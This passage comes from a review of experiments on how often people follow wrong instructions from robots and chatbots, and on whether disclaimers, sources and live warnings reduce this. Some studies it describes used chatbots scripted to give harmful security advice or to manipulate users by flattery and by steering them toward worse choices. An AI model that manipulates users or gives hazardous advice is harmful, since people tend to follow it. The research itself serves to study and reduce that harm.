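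This is good evidence that a recent failure does little to stop people following a machine, but weaker evidence that they follow plainly wrong instructions, because the direction to the back exit was not plainly wrong. Buildings often have exits that visitors don't know about, and people in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of the door they came in by. An evacuation robot would be useful partly because it could correct that habit. The marked doorway was also easier to miss than it sounds. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in the slide presentation *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot. Drivers in a simulator similarly missed a "no left turn" sign.

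The researchers also ran three small follow-up groups in which the robot's failings were more obvious. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. People still followed it in the emergency. Wagner lists five people in the group with an "immobilized" robot and six in the group that received "incorrect guidance". Georgia Tech Research Institute gives a total of 42 volunteers, so the broken-robot group probably had five.

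The group of six is the only one in which the instruction was obviously bad. During the emergency, the robot directed them towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Most of them, meaning at least four, did not leave safely by the way they had entered. Georgia Tech Research Institute states only that "some" followed the robot's direction, so not all of these people necessarily tried to get into the dark room. Others may have waited in the hallway, which could also be fatal in a real fire. The obvious error reduced the robot's influence, but most of the group still did not get to safety. If two of the six left safely, the true share of people who would do so could be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

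The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that errors during the emergency were "the only method we found" to stop people following the robot. People can easily explain away a mistake the robot made ten minutes earlier, especially if it now seems to be working, but a dark, blocked doorway is harder to dismiss because they have to climb through it.

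Evacuations simulated on a computer have involved many more participants, who were much less obedient. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) reports that 75% of participants followed a robot towards an exit when nothing suggested that it was wrong. The share fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was fleeing in the opposite direction, and fewer than 12% if both were true.

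The crowd alone reduced the share of participants who followed the robot by 30 percentage points, the earlier mistake alone by 15, and the two together by at least 63. Participants may have been able to explain away either sign of trouble on its own. The crowd also gave them someone else to follow if they doubted the robot. People in the real hallway had no crowd, and their alternative was to walk back through the smoke on their own judgment.

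Compliance in the simulations also depended heavily on how the robots gave directions. When several robots passed people from one to the next instead of one robot leading them all the way, only 27% followed, even when the robots had made no mistakes and there was no crowd. Everyone followed the robot in the hallway experiment, but that experiment tested one robot in one building, so it does not show that nearly everyone obeys robots in emergencies.

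### Strange requests from a faulty robot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) studied compliance in a home rather than an emergency. Participants spent time with a companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes, and the robot then made several unusual requests. The mistakes lowered people's opinion of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but had little effect on whether they did what it asked. As in the laptop study, people's stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour.

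The type of request did matter, and people seemed to respond differently depending on whether they could undo the effects. This is mildly reassuring, since serious injuries usually can't be undone, but it protects people only if they foresee the injury. A driver who turns onto a dirt track probably assumes they can turn back, and someone who skips a pill may assume they can take it tomorrow.

An odd request is also different from a dangerous one, since a guest may humour a strange robot out of curiosity about what it will ask for next. The experiment is most useful as a second piece of evidence, from a calm setting, that seeing a machine make mistakes does not by itself make people disobey it.

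### Wrong answers to easy questions

A question that everyone can answer is a cleaner test of an obvious error. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 online workers wrong AI recommendations on simple image-classification tasks that people do perfectly on their own. They based the design on classic conformity experiments, in which people go along with a group's answer against their better judgment.

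In *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, a conference paper on three such studies with 1,085 workers, Liel and Zalmanson (2023) report that participants rejected the wrong recommendations on most tasks but followed them on 8.8% to 26.5%. Since hardly anyone gets these tasks wrong alone, nearly all of those errors must be due to the recommendations.

People do worse when the images are harder. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants identified animals and compared the sizes of crowds. Without advice, they were right about 59% of the time on the animals and 72% on the crowds. Wrong recommendations made them perform about 36% worse on both tasks. The experiments differed in participants and design, so how obvious the errors were cannot explain the whole gap between them.

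Liel and Zalmanson found that workers accepted an AI's wrong answers to trivial questions partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with it. Workers were also more likely to conform to the AI than to identical recommendations from people. An early version of the research, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), also found that recommendations attributed to an AI were more persuasive than those attributed to a crowd.

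Some of this discomfort may be particular to paid online work. A worker whose client can refuse to pay may reasonably suspect that the client wants the AI's answer, whatever the picture shows. A bored worker may click on the suggested answer without looking at the picture. These explanations don't apply very well to someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash, but they do apply to employees who have to approve an AI's decisions all day. Such employees are a poor safeguard if they can see that the AI is wrong but find it awkward to disagree.

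### Tempting mistakes in reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The mistake is easy to miss, but checking the sum makes it obvious.

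In the three experiments, 1,372 people each tried to solve seven puzzles. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot. The researchers had made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, a difference of only about 13 percentage points.

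The 79.8% applies only to puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. They did so on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to err, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. The 79.8% is probably the better guide to ordinary chatbot use, since people who receive a chatbot's advice have usually asked for it. The 42% is closer to what would happen if people had a chatbot available but could also manage without it.

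Neither figure shows how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because people often give the same wrong answers without it. People without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to err, accuracy was 31.5%, about 14 points lower. The whole drop must come from the 52.8% of those puzzles on which people consulted it, so accuracy there fell by about 27 points. If the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, their accuracy fell from 46% to 19%, and they seem to have lost nearly 60% of the right answers they would have reached alone. The physicians in the skin study gave up 35% of their right answers, but they had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's.

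Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. They replaced 19.7% with the right answer and 7.1% with a different wrong one. The term somewhat overstates the evidence, because it also covers participants who thought hard and arrived at the same tempting answer. Participants' confidence is better evidence that they were not checking. Those with the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

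#### Time pressure

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% for participants without a time limit. They followed 67.4% of the right answers, compared with 80.3% for the others, perhaps partly because some ran out of time. Participants with the time limit followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

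Like the countdown in the tumour-cell study, this one did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice, but it did make it harder for them to find the right answer. In the pooled results, people under time pressure who received a wrong answer found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual, while the share of failed attempts to overrule the chatbot rose to 13.8%. The equivalent in an emergency would be someone who realises that the robot is wrong but has no time to find another exit.

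#### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The incentives and feedback reduced the rate at which participants followed the AI's wrong answers from 80.0% to 57.7%, and raised the rate for its right answers from 87.6% to 92.2%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to 34.5, so participants did not simply become more cautious.

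Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the money. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered them AI advice that was nearly always wrong. These errors are very hard to spot, because nobody can work out the answer by thinking. Participants could always decline to answer.

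In one of the five experiments, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without the AI and only 10% when it was available, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with the AI asked for its advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Their accuracy rose to 17%, far below that of people without the AI. Money alone seems to help a little, so feedback probably explains much of the larger improvement among Shaw and Nave's participants. This would fit the experiment in which people learned to discount an AI that was always wrong only if they found out the correct answers.

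Marcoccia and colleagues mainly studied how often people declined to answer. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could ask it declined 3% of the time. This matters for hazardous instructions because waiting until you know more is often the safe choice, and an AI that always has an answer makes people less likely to wait.

### Advice that clashed with what people knew

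The laptop study by Lit and colleagues comes closer to an ordinary hazardous instruction, because the chatbot told people to do something they could do on the spot. Each of the 15 participants received bad advice on two tasks. Eight followed all of it, four followed some and three followed none.

If the eight followed both pieces of bad advice and the four followed one each, they completed 20 of the 30 tasks as the chatbot advised. Lit and colleagues count only 16, possibly because they left out tasks that participants did not consider finished. For example, one confused participant left the laptop unencrypted and said the task was incomplete. The compliance rate is 53% or 67%, depending on whether such cases count.

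Some of the bad advice was easier than the rest for an ordinary computer user to recognise as bad. The table shows how many participants trusted it on each task. Two of the 30 ratings are missing.

| Bad advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Loosen the firewall settings | 3 | 3 |
| Choose a short, familiar password | 2 | 3 |
| Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
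| Turn off the screen lock or set a very long delay | 1 | 5 |

People did not need much technical knowledge to reject the advice at the bottom of the table, since anyone can imagine a stranger using an unlocked laptop. Running several antivirus programs is also a mistake, but it sounds like an extra layer of defence, and one participant called it "a smart move". The participants who rejected it had already learned that a computer should run only one.

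The exception was bad advice about passwords, which the researchers expected people to spot easily. One participant refused to use three letters, but others made weak passwords, including one who doubted the advice and still combined a person's name with a pet's. The chatbot had told people that long passwords were an outdated requirement, which was believable because most people have seen password rules change. An absurd instruction seems less absurd when the machine gives a reason for it, just as GPT-4V's explanation made a wrong diagnosis of a mole more convincing.

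Participants also judged the chatbot by what they could check, such as whether a button was where the chatbot had said. One person's trust rating rose from two to three while the chatbot was advising them to turn off the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the settings page were accurate. Another lost all trust in it after trying to follow its firewall directions in the wrong program. People may therefore notice trivial mistakes more readily than important ones, and a chatbot that gives accurate directions earns trust that its security advice may not deserve.

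Recognising bad advice did not always stop people from following it. Of nine participants who gave the chatbot low ratings for trust, five ignored its advice and four followed it. One of the four loosened the firewall as the chatbot had told them to, then said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely.

### How much an obvious error protects

Compliance varies so much between experiments that the best estimate comes from comparing obvious and less obvious errors within the same study. Three studies allow some version of this comparison, but they measure different things.

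| | What the researchers counted | Less obvious error | More obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a real hallway | People who did not leave by the way they came in | 26 of 26 | at least 4 of 6 |
| Robot in a simulation | People who followed the robot | 75% | under 12% |
| Laptop chatbot | Ratings that showed trust in the advice | 7 of 12 (58%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

In the simulation row, the 75% comes from people who had no sign that the robot was wrong, and the 12% from people who had seen both an earlier mistake by the robot and a crowd going the other way. The laptop row compares the antivirus and firewall advice with the encryption and screen lock advice. It leaves out passwords, which were familiar to everyone but came with a persuasive excuse.

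The laptop study is the most relevant to chatbots, but compliance has to be estimated from trust. If everyone who trusted the advice followed it, and four in nine of those who distrusted it did too, people would have followed about 77% of the less obvious bad advice and 55% of the more obvious. The same assumptions give 66% for all five tasks together, close to the 20 of 30 worked out above, so they are not far off on average.

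They probably overstate compliance with the obvious advice, though. Someone who doubts advice about a screen lock can just leave the lock on, but may not know what else to do when they doubt advice about a firewall. If none of the doubters had followed the obvious advice, the rate would have been 18%. The true rate is likely between 18% and 55%, compared with roughly 77% for the less obvious advice.

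A reasonable estimate is that people follow a plainly wrong instruction about half as often as a subtly wrong one. The laptop figures are consistent with anything from about a quarter as often to about 70% as often. The simulation suggests a larger protective effect, and the hallway experiment a smaller one. With numbers this small, the estimate is mainly useful for ruling out both extremes. Making an error obvious clearly helps, but developers would be wrong to assume that nobody would follow an absurd instruction.

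Even on tasks that people can do perfectly alone, online workers followed 8.8% to 26.5% of wrong recommendations. Unlike these workers, who did not need advice, people who ask a chatbot for help usually feel they need it. They could therefore follow equally plain errors more often, though they also have more at stake than an online worker sorting pictures.

The estimate also depends on who reads the instruction. The firewall advice would have looked absurd to a network engineer, but it fooled half of the participants who rated it. Developers and their testers usually know more than their users, so they will tend to overestimate how many dangerous replies are obviously dangerous to users.

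### Whether participants thought they were safe

The main objection to these experiments is that people in a laboratory may feel safe or want to please the experimenter. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the robot researchers considered whether their participants had realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

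According to Wagner, participants gave the simulated fire low scores for realism. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* explains that a convincing fake emergency is difficult to create, because people know they are in an experiment and word of a sham spreads quickly around a university. A student who suspects that the smoke is fake has an obvious reason to follow the robot, since the experiment is presumably about the robot.

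But a feeling of safety doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people in the computer simulations, where nobody could get hurt, were much less willing to follow a robot that had made a mistake than people with a physical robot were. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling real danger may increase people's trust in a faulty robot, perhaps because they want to hand over responsibility for the decision. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't settle it, because a physical robot in a university building probably also puts more social pressure on people than a robot on a screen.

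The objection applies more strongly to the laptop study, because its instructions told people to act on the chatbot's advice. Lit and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew they were being observed and may have felt they had to finish the tasks whatever the chatbot said, but argue that an employee with a company chatbot would be under similar pressure. The objection is weaker for the puzzle experiments, since nobody had to open the chatbot and people left it closed almost half the time.

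Experiments that varied the stakes mostly support a weaker form of the objection. Online workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life, and money combined with feedback made people reject wrong answers about twice as often. The prospect of injury should have a stronger effect than a few cents, provided that people recognise the danger. Laboratory experiments therefore probably overestimate how often people follow instructions that look dangerous. But people have no reason to be more careful at home than in the laboratory when an instruction looks harmless.

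The best evidence against the stronger form of the objection comes from people who did not know they were in an experiment. Wagner summarises a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received warnings about security, but 80% opened the door when the robot gave an excuse for needing to get in. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

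Some of the students may have thought of the bomb only in hindsight, and most probably considered it very unlikely. Opening a door for a robot is also a favour, which is different from following its advice. But the students can't have been trying to complete an experiment they didn't know about. If they complied out of politeness, then politeness could get someone hurt outside a laboratory too. The drivers who passed several signs and a gate on their way to an airport runway in Alaska also had no experimenter to please.

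Pressure from an experimenter should raise compliance with both obvious and subtle errors, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects either rate. It may still hide some of the difference, because a person who turns off the screen lock on a researcher's computer might well refuse to do it on their own computer, while their answer to a plausible question about firewalls would stay the same. Outside the laboratory, people may therefore follow plainly wrong instructions somewhat less than half as often as subtle ones, at least when they have time to think and know what to do instead.

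## Experiments on warnings and disclaimers

People follow an obviously wrong instruction roughly half as often as a subtly wrong one, so a warning that made subtle errors obvious could prevent a lot of harm. Most chatbot warnings are disclaimers, which don't make errors easier to spot.

### What a warning has to do

Researchers studied warnings on consumer products for decades before chatbots existed. In a document on recalls, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) says that people must notice a warning, understand it, evaluate it and act on it. A warning can fail at any of these steps. If, hypothetically, 70% of the people who reached each step completed it, only 24% of users would do what the warning asked. Whether people act also depends on whether they have a convenient alternative. A sign on a broken door has little effect unless there is another door nearby, and advice to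 see a doctor will probably have less effect on someone who would have to wait a month for an appointment.

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) pooled the experiments available at the time. A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), covered 243 results from 66 articles, more than three times as many results as any earlier one. It found a correlation of 0.39 between labels about using a product safely and people's behaviour, compared with 0.18 for labels that urge people to cut down or stop.

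If half of a group sees a label and half of the whole group behaves safely, a correlation of 0.18 means that 59% of those who saw the label behave safely, compared with 41% of those who didn't. A correlation of 0.39 means about 70% compared with 30%.

A chatbot disclaimer is more like a label meant to stop a behavior, because it is meant to hold people back from something they want to do. The lower figure is therefore probably the better benchmark. Even that may overstate a disclaimer's effect, because "AI can make mistakes" doesn't name a danger the way a cigarette label does.

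### A disclaimer after harmful advice

*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), a follow-up to the 2018 study of voice assistants, is the most direct test of a medical disclaimer. Thirty-two adults each read four questions aloud to simulated assistants that a researcher secretly controlled. In one question, a person with asthma who takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache. The assistant repeated each question, either correctly or in garbled form, and then gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful for the person described. Half the time it added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

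In 54 of the 128 trials (42%), participants then said they would have followed the harmful advice. In 43 trials they wanted more information, in 23 they would have contacted a health professional, and in eight they would have done nothing.

After a disclaimer, participants said they would contact a professional in 19 of 64 trials, compared with 4 of 64 without one. The paper's test statistics do not match these counts, but the difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

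The paper doesn't report how often people followed the advice with and without the disclaimer, which matters more for safety, but a rough estimate is possible. The disclaimer led to 15 more decisions to contact a professional, so there must have been 15 fewer decisions of other kinds. If each of the other kinds fell in proportion to how common it was, people followed the harmful advice in about 31 of 64 trials without the disclaimer and 23 of 64 with it, a reduction of about a quarter.

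The reduction could have been larger. If all 15 decisions came from people who would otherwise have followed the advice, the counts would be about 20 and 34, though the researchers would probably have reported such a clear difference. The reduction could also have been zero if the people who chose to call a doctor would otherwise have looked the drug up.

These are all stated intentions, and participants heard the word "doctor" moments before being asked what they would do. Some may have repeated it because it was the obvious responsible answer. Participants who chose to contact a professional also rated themselves slightly less likely to follow through (6.2 out of 7) than those who chose to look for more information (6.8).

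How accurately the assistant repeated the question made a clearer difference to whether people would have followed its advice. They would have done so in 21 of 64 trials after a garbled repetition and 33 of 64 after a correct one. A garbled repetition works like a specific warning, because it shows that this particular answer may answer the wrong question. But Bickmore and colleagues had every assistant repeat the question in some form, so part of the gap may come from correct repetitions making people more confident. Participants said in interviews that correct repetitions did reassure them, although the advice that followed was always harmful. Current chatbots rarely garble a question, so restating it will mostly reassure people.

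### General reminders to be sceptical

All the advice in that experiment was harmful, so the experiment can't show whether a disclaimer also makes people less likely to follow good advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people who sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with advice that they believed came from an AI. Some were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice, while the others received neutral instructions.

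The sceptical instruction made almost no difference. People who received it accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% for those who did not, and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 85.9%. Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, was about 41 percentage points with the instruction and 40 without it.

In this experiment, when people had sorted an image correctly on their own and then received wrong advice, they switched to the wrong answer 34.3% of the time with the sceptical instruction and 34.8% of the time without it. The figure for physicians in the skin study was almost the same, at 35%, although the participants here were students and online workers sorting shapes and photographs.

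Participants received the instruction only once, at the start, whereas a chatbot's disclaimer usually stays on the screen. Peters and Scharlau mention an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a constantly visible disclaimer did reduce reliance on wrong answers. But repetition doesn't reliably help, since adding "Verify" to every prompt had no effect on the students in Skitka's experiment.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considers. In one experiment it cites, Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

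A longer warning may not be enough either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by Spearing and colleagues, describes an experiment with a misleading article written by AI. Some participants saw only a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes, while others first read an explanation of why it makes them. According to Blanchard and colleagues, such measures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims.

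Describing a system's particular weaknesses seems more promising. In work cited by the review, Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. An example of such a warning would be a notice that a chatbot often misses drug interactions.

Surveys add little to these experiments. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges between a patient and a chatbot. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% across replies without one. The replies also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect.

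Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate paragraphs of advice and found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, slightly below the 3.23 to 3.40 given by people who saw one, so the ratings are weak evidence. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. A participant in the experiment by Bickmore and colleagues similarly thought a disclaimer was the mark of a "real company".

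### Warnings at the moment of decision

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a cartoon dog that sits beside a chatbot conversation and barks when a second AI model detects manipulation. The dog names the suspected kind of manipulation and asks the user a question about the message.

The researchers had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. They had scripted ten of its 28 messages to steer people, for example by flattering them or by praising a hotel that cost more than its neighbour and had lower ratings. After each of these messages, participants chose whether to go along with the chatbot.

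| What participants received | Share of steered suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, which they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, which they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand and a writing exercise | 59.3% |

Only the dismissible warning produced a statistically significant reduction, of 18 percentage points. With 30 people in each group, the true reduction could be from about 8 to 28 points. The experiment is also too small to show that this format is better than the other three, but it suggests that requiring a written reply isn't worth the annoyance.

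The warning seems to have worked especially well where people could check the facts. In a choice between two hotels, participants had links to both hotels' real ratings and prices. Half of those without a warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning. But this was one of ten choices, and the researchers did not report all ten in the same detail, so the others probably showed smaller effects.

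Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted messages. People who received the dismissible warning were no more likely to flag one, and afterwards they did not report noticing more manipulation. This does not fully fit the idea that people must evaluate a warning before they act on it. The warning alone may have been enough to make them pause over a choice, or they may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to flag it.

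Few of the suggestions were dangerous. The closest to a hazardous instruction was advice to put client names and internal messages into the presentation. Across all five groups, participants accepted this advice and a suggestion to overeat on holiday in 60% of cases, or 73% excluding people who gave no answer. Participants didn't have to give the presentation or pay for the hotel, so they had little reason to be careful.

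### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources can also alert people to a specific error if the sources contradict the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had three links.

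| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Sources made people agree more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong. Explanations made people agree more often in both cases, and adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

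Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some participants who did click changed their answer after finding that the page contradicted Theta. Others treated missing links as a bad sign, and 29 participants said they had rejected answers for this reason. Rejecting answers without links would not help them against a chatbot that adds links to everything.

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta was wrong. But the passages CORA cited to physicians in the skin study often seemed to support its mistakes. Sources therefore protect people only if they expose the error, and a developer can't assume they will.

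Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which readers could have used to refute the claim. People still agreed with 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

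### What chatbots tell patients

Two studies of medical answers seem to disagree completely about how often chatbots warn people. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to an average of 0.97% across four later models. Two of these, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never gave a disclaimer.

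In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) collected 908 answers to real patients' questions from four models in July 2025. Of these answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional. Sharma and colleagues instead counted statements that the model is not a doctor, and deliberately excluded suggestions to consult one. By 2025, chatbots had almost stopped describing their own limits but still advised nearly everyone to see a professional.

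Advice that nearly everyone receives gives a patient little information, and ordinary referrals to a professional have become more like disclaimers. A doctor and a psychologist judged 77 of the 227 questions to be of low urgency, meaning that self-care or a later appointment would do. The published counts imply that at least 57% of the answers to these questions still told the person outright to see a professional. Urgent referrals can work as specific warnings because they were much more selective. Only 15 of the 213 answers that told people to get help urgently were replies to low-urgency questions.

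Reis did not assess whether the rest of each answer was correct, and a reply that recommends a doctor can also contain a hazardous instruction. Both studies tested models that are well over a year old, and neither covers the notices that chatbot apps display around the conversation.

### False alarms and habituation

People pay less attention to warnings as they get used to them. According to Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings is that people who are familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. Several participants in the voice assistant experiment predicted that they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. Bowen Wan would have received a disclaimer tens of thousands of times a year if every reply had included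 one.

None of the experiments followed people for long enough to measure whether they pay less attention to a chatbot's warnings over time. Bickmore and colleagues acknowledge that they captured only first impressions, and participants used the cartoon dog for less than an hour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which changing a warning's appearance slowed the loss of attention.

Specific warnings should lose their effect more slowly if they are rare and usually right, but the cartoon dog's warnings were frequent and often wrong. In the group that could dismiss them, the dog barked an average of 12.8 times per person. About four of those barks were false alarms, set off by messages that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative, and the dog barked at about 23% of such messages.

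These error rates were tolerable in an experiment where more than a third of the messages were manipulative. If only one reply in 1,000 were hazardous, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 260 false alarms for every hazard it caught, and users would quickly learn to ignore it. A detector for real conversations would have to be far more accurate.

### How much warnings help

The table compares how often people followed bad advice with and without each kind of warning. The second row uses the estimate worked out above.

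| | Followed bad advice without it | Followed bad advice with it | Relative reduction | Effect on following good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be sceptical (Peters and Scharlau) | 46.0% | 44.2% | 4% | 85.9% to 85.1% |
| Medical disclaimer (Bickmore and colleagues) | about 48% | about 36% | about 25% | not tested |
| Dismissible warning (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | 71.7% | 53.7% | 25% | not reported |
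| Garbled instead of correct repetition (Bickmore and colleagues) | 51.6% | 32.8% | 36% | not tested |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78.2% | 68.2% | 13% | 67.2% to 73.4% |
| Contradictory instead of consistent explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 83.3% | 69.7% | 16% | not tested |

Disclaimers plausibly reduce how often people follow bad advice by between 0% and 25%. The reduction is probably below 10%, because the top of the range depends on an estimate from stated intentions, while the largest experiment that recorded people's choices found almost no effect. Specific warnings plausibly reduce it by 15% to 40%, with 25% as the best single guess. If 50 in 100 people would otherwise follow a hazardous instruction, more than 45 would probably still follow it after a disclaimer, and between 30 and 43 after a specific warning.

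Both ranges come from people seeing a warning for the first few times, so they are probably too optimistic for regular users. But almost nobody in these experiments had anything at stake, and a specific warning about a real injury could well have more effect than one about a hotel. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues can't narrow the ranges, because all of its participants saw a caution.

Disclaimers do not seem to improve discrimination. The sceptical instruction lowered acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar, tiny amounts.

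Specific warnings should help people tell good advice from bad as long as they appear mostly on bad advice, but only the experiment with sources measured this directly. If the cartoon dog's false alarms put people off as much as its correct warnings did, they would have reduced how often people followed ordinary suggestions by about 6%, compared with the 25% reduction for manipulative ones. That loss is worth accepting when the bad advice is dangerous. Combining payment with feedback worked even better in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but a chatbot can rarely give such feedback on medical advice.

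Specific warnings also have a practical limit, because a developer whose software can detect a hazardous reply should usually block or correct it instead. Warnings make more sense when the danger depends on information about the user that the chatbot doesn't have. For example, a reply that recommends aspirin for a headache can add that people who take blood thinners should not use it. This warning requires no error detector, and it gives only people who take blood thinners a reason to stop.

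## Trials and surveys of what people did after the conversation

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people chose or intended within an hour or two, but not whether anyone later stopped taking a medicine or quit a job. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done.

### A 20-minute talk with GPT-4o

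In July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to nine groups. Eight groups talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions differed across these groups in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, or included personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked about a hobby. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, and dropout rates were similar in every group.

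| Participants | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby group | 59.5% |
| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| – chatbot had personal information | 77.7% |
| – chatbot did not have it | 73.6% |
| People who discussed health | 73.0% |
| People who discussed relationships | 70.5% |
| People who discussed careers | 64.8% |
| People with very severe problems | 62% |

In the headline result, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of people who had only chatted about a hobby. The difference is 16 percentage points (uncertainty range 10 to 22), so the headline figure does not show that a chatbot can get three in four people to act on its advice.

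The hobby group's answers may show that many people say yes to such a question whatever the advice was, because they half remember it, would have done the same thing anyway or want to be helpful. If so, the 16-point difference is a better guide to the chatbot's influence than the 75.6%. But the hobby chatbot gave advice too, and some of it was probably easy and pleasant to follow. If those participants did follow it, the 75.6% may be accurate.

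The trial didn't include a group that got no advice, so it can't show exactly what share of people did something because GPT-4o suggested it. The share is probably between 16% and 76%, but it could be below 16% if people who had just discussed a personal problem were more likely to act on it even without advice.

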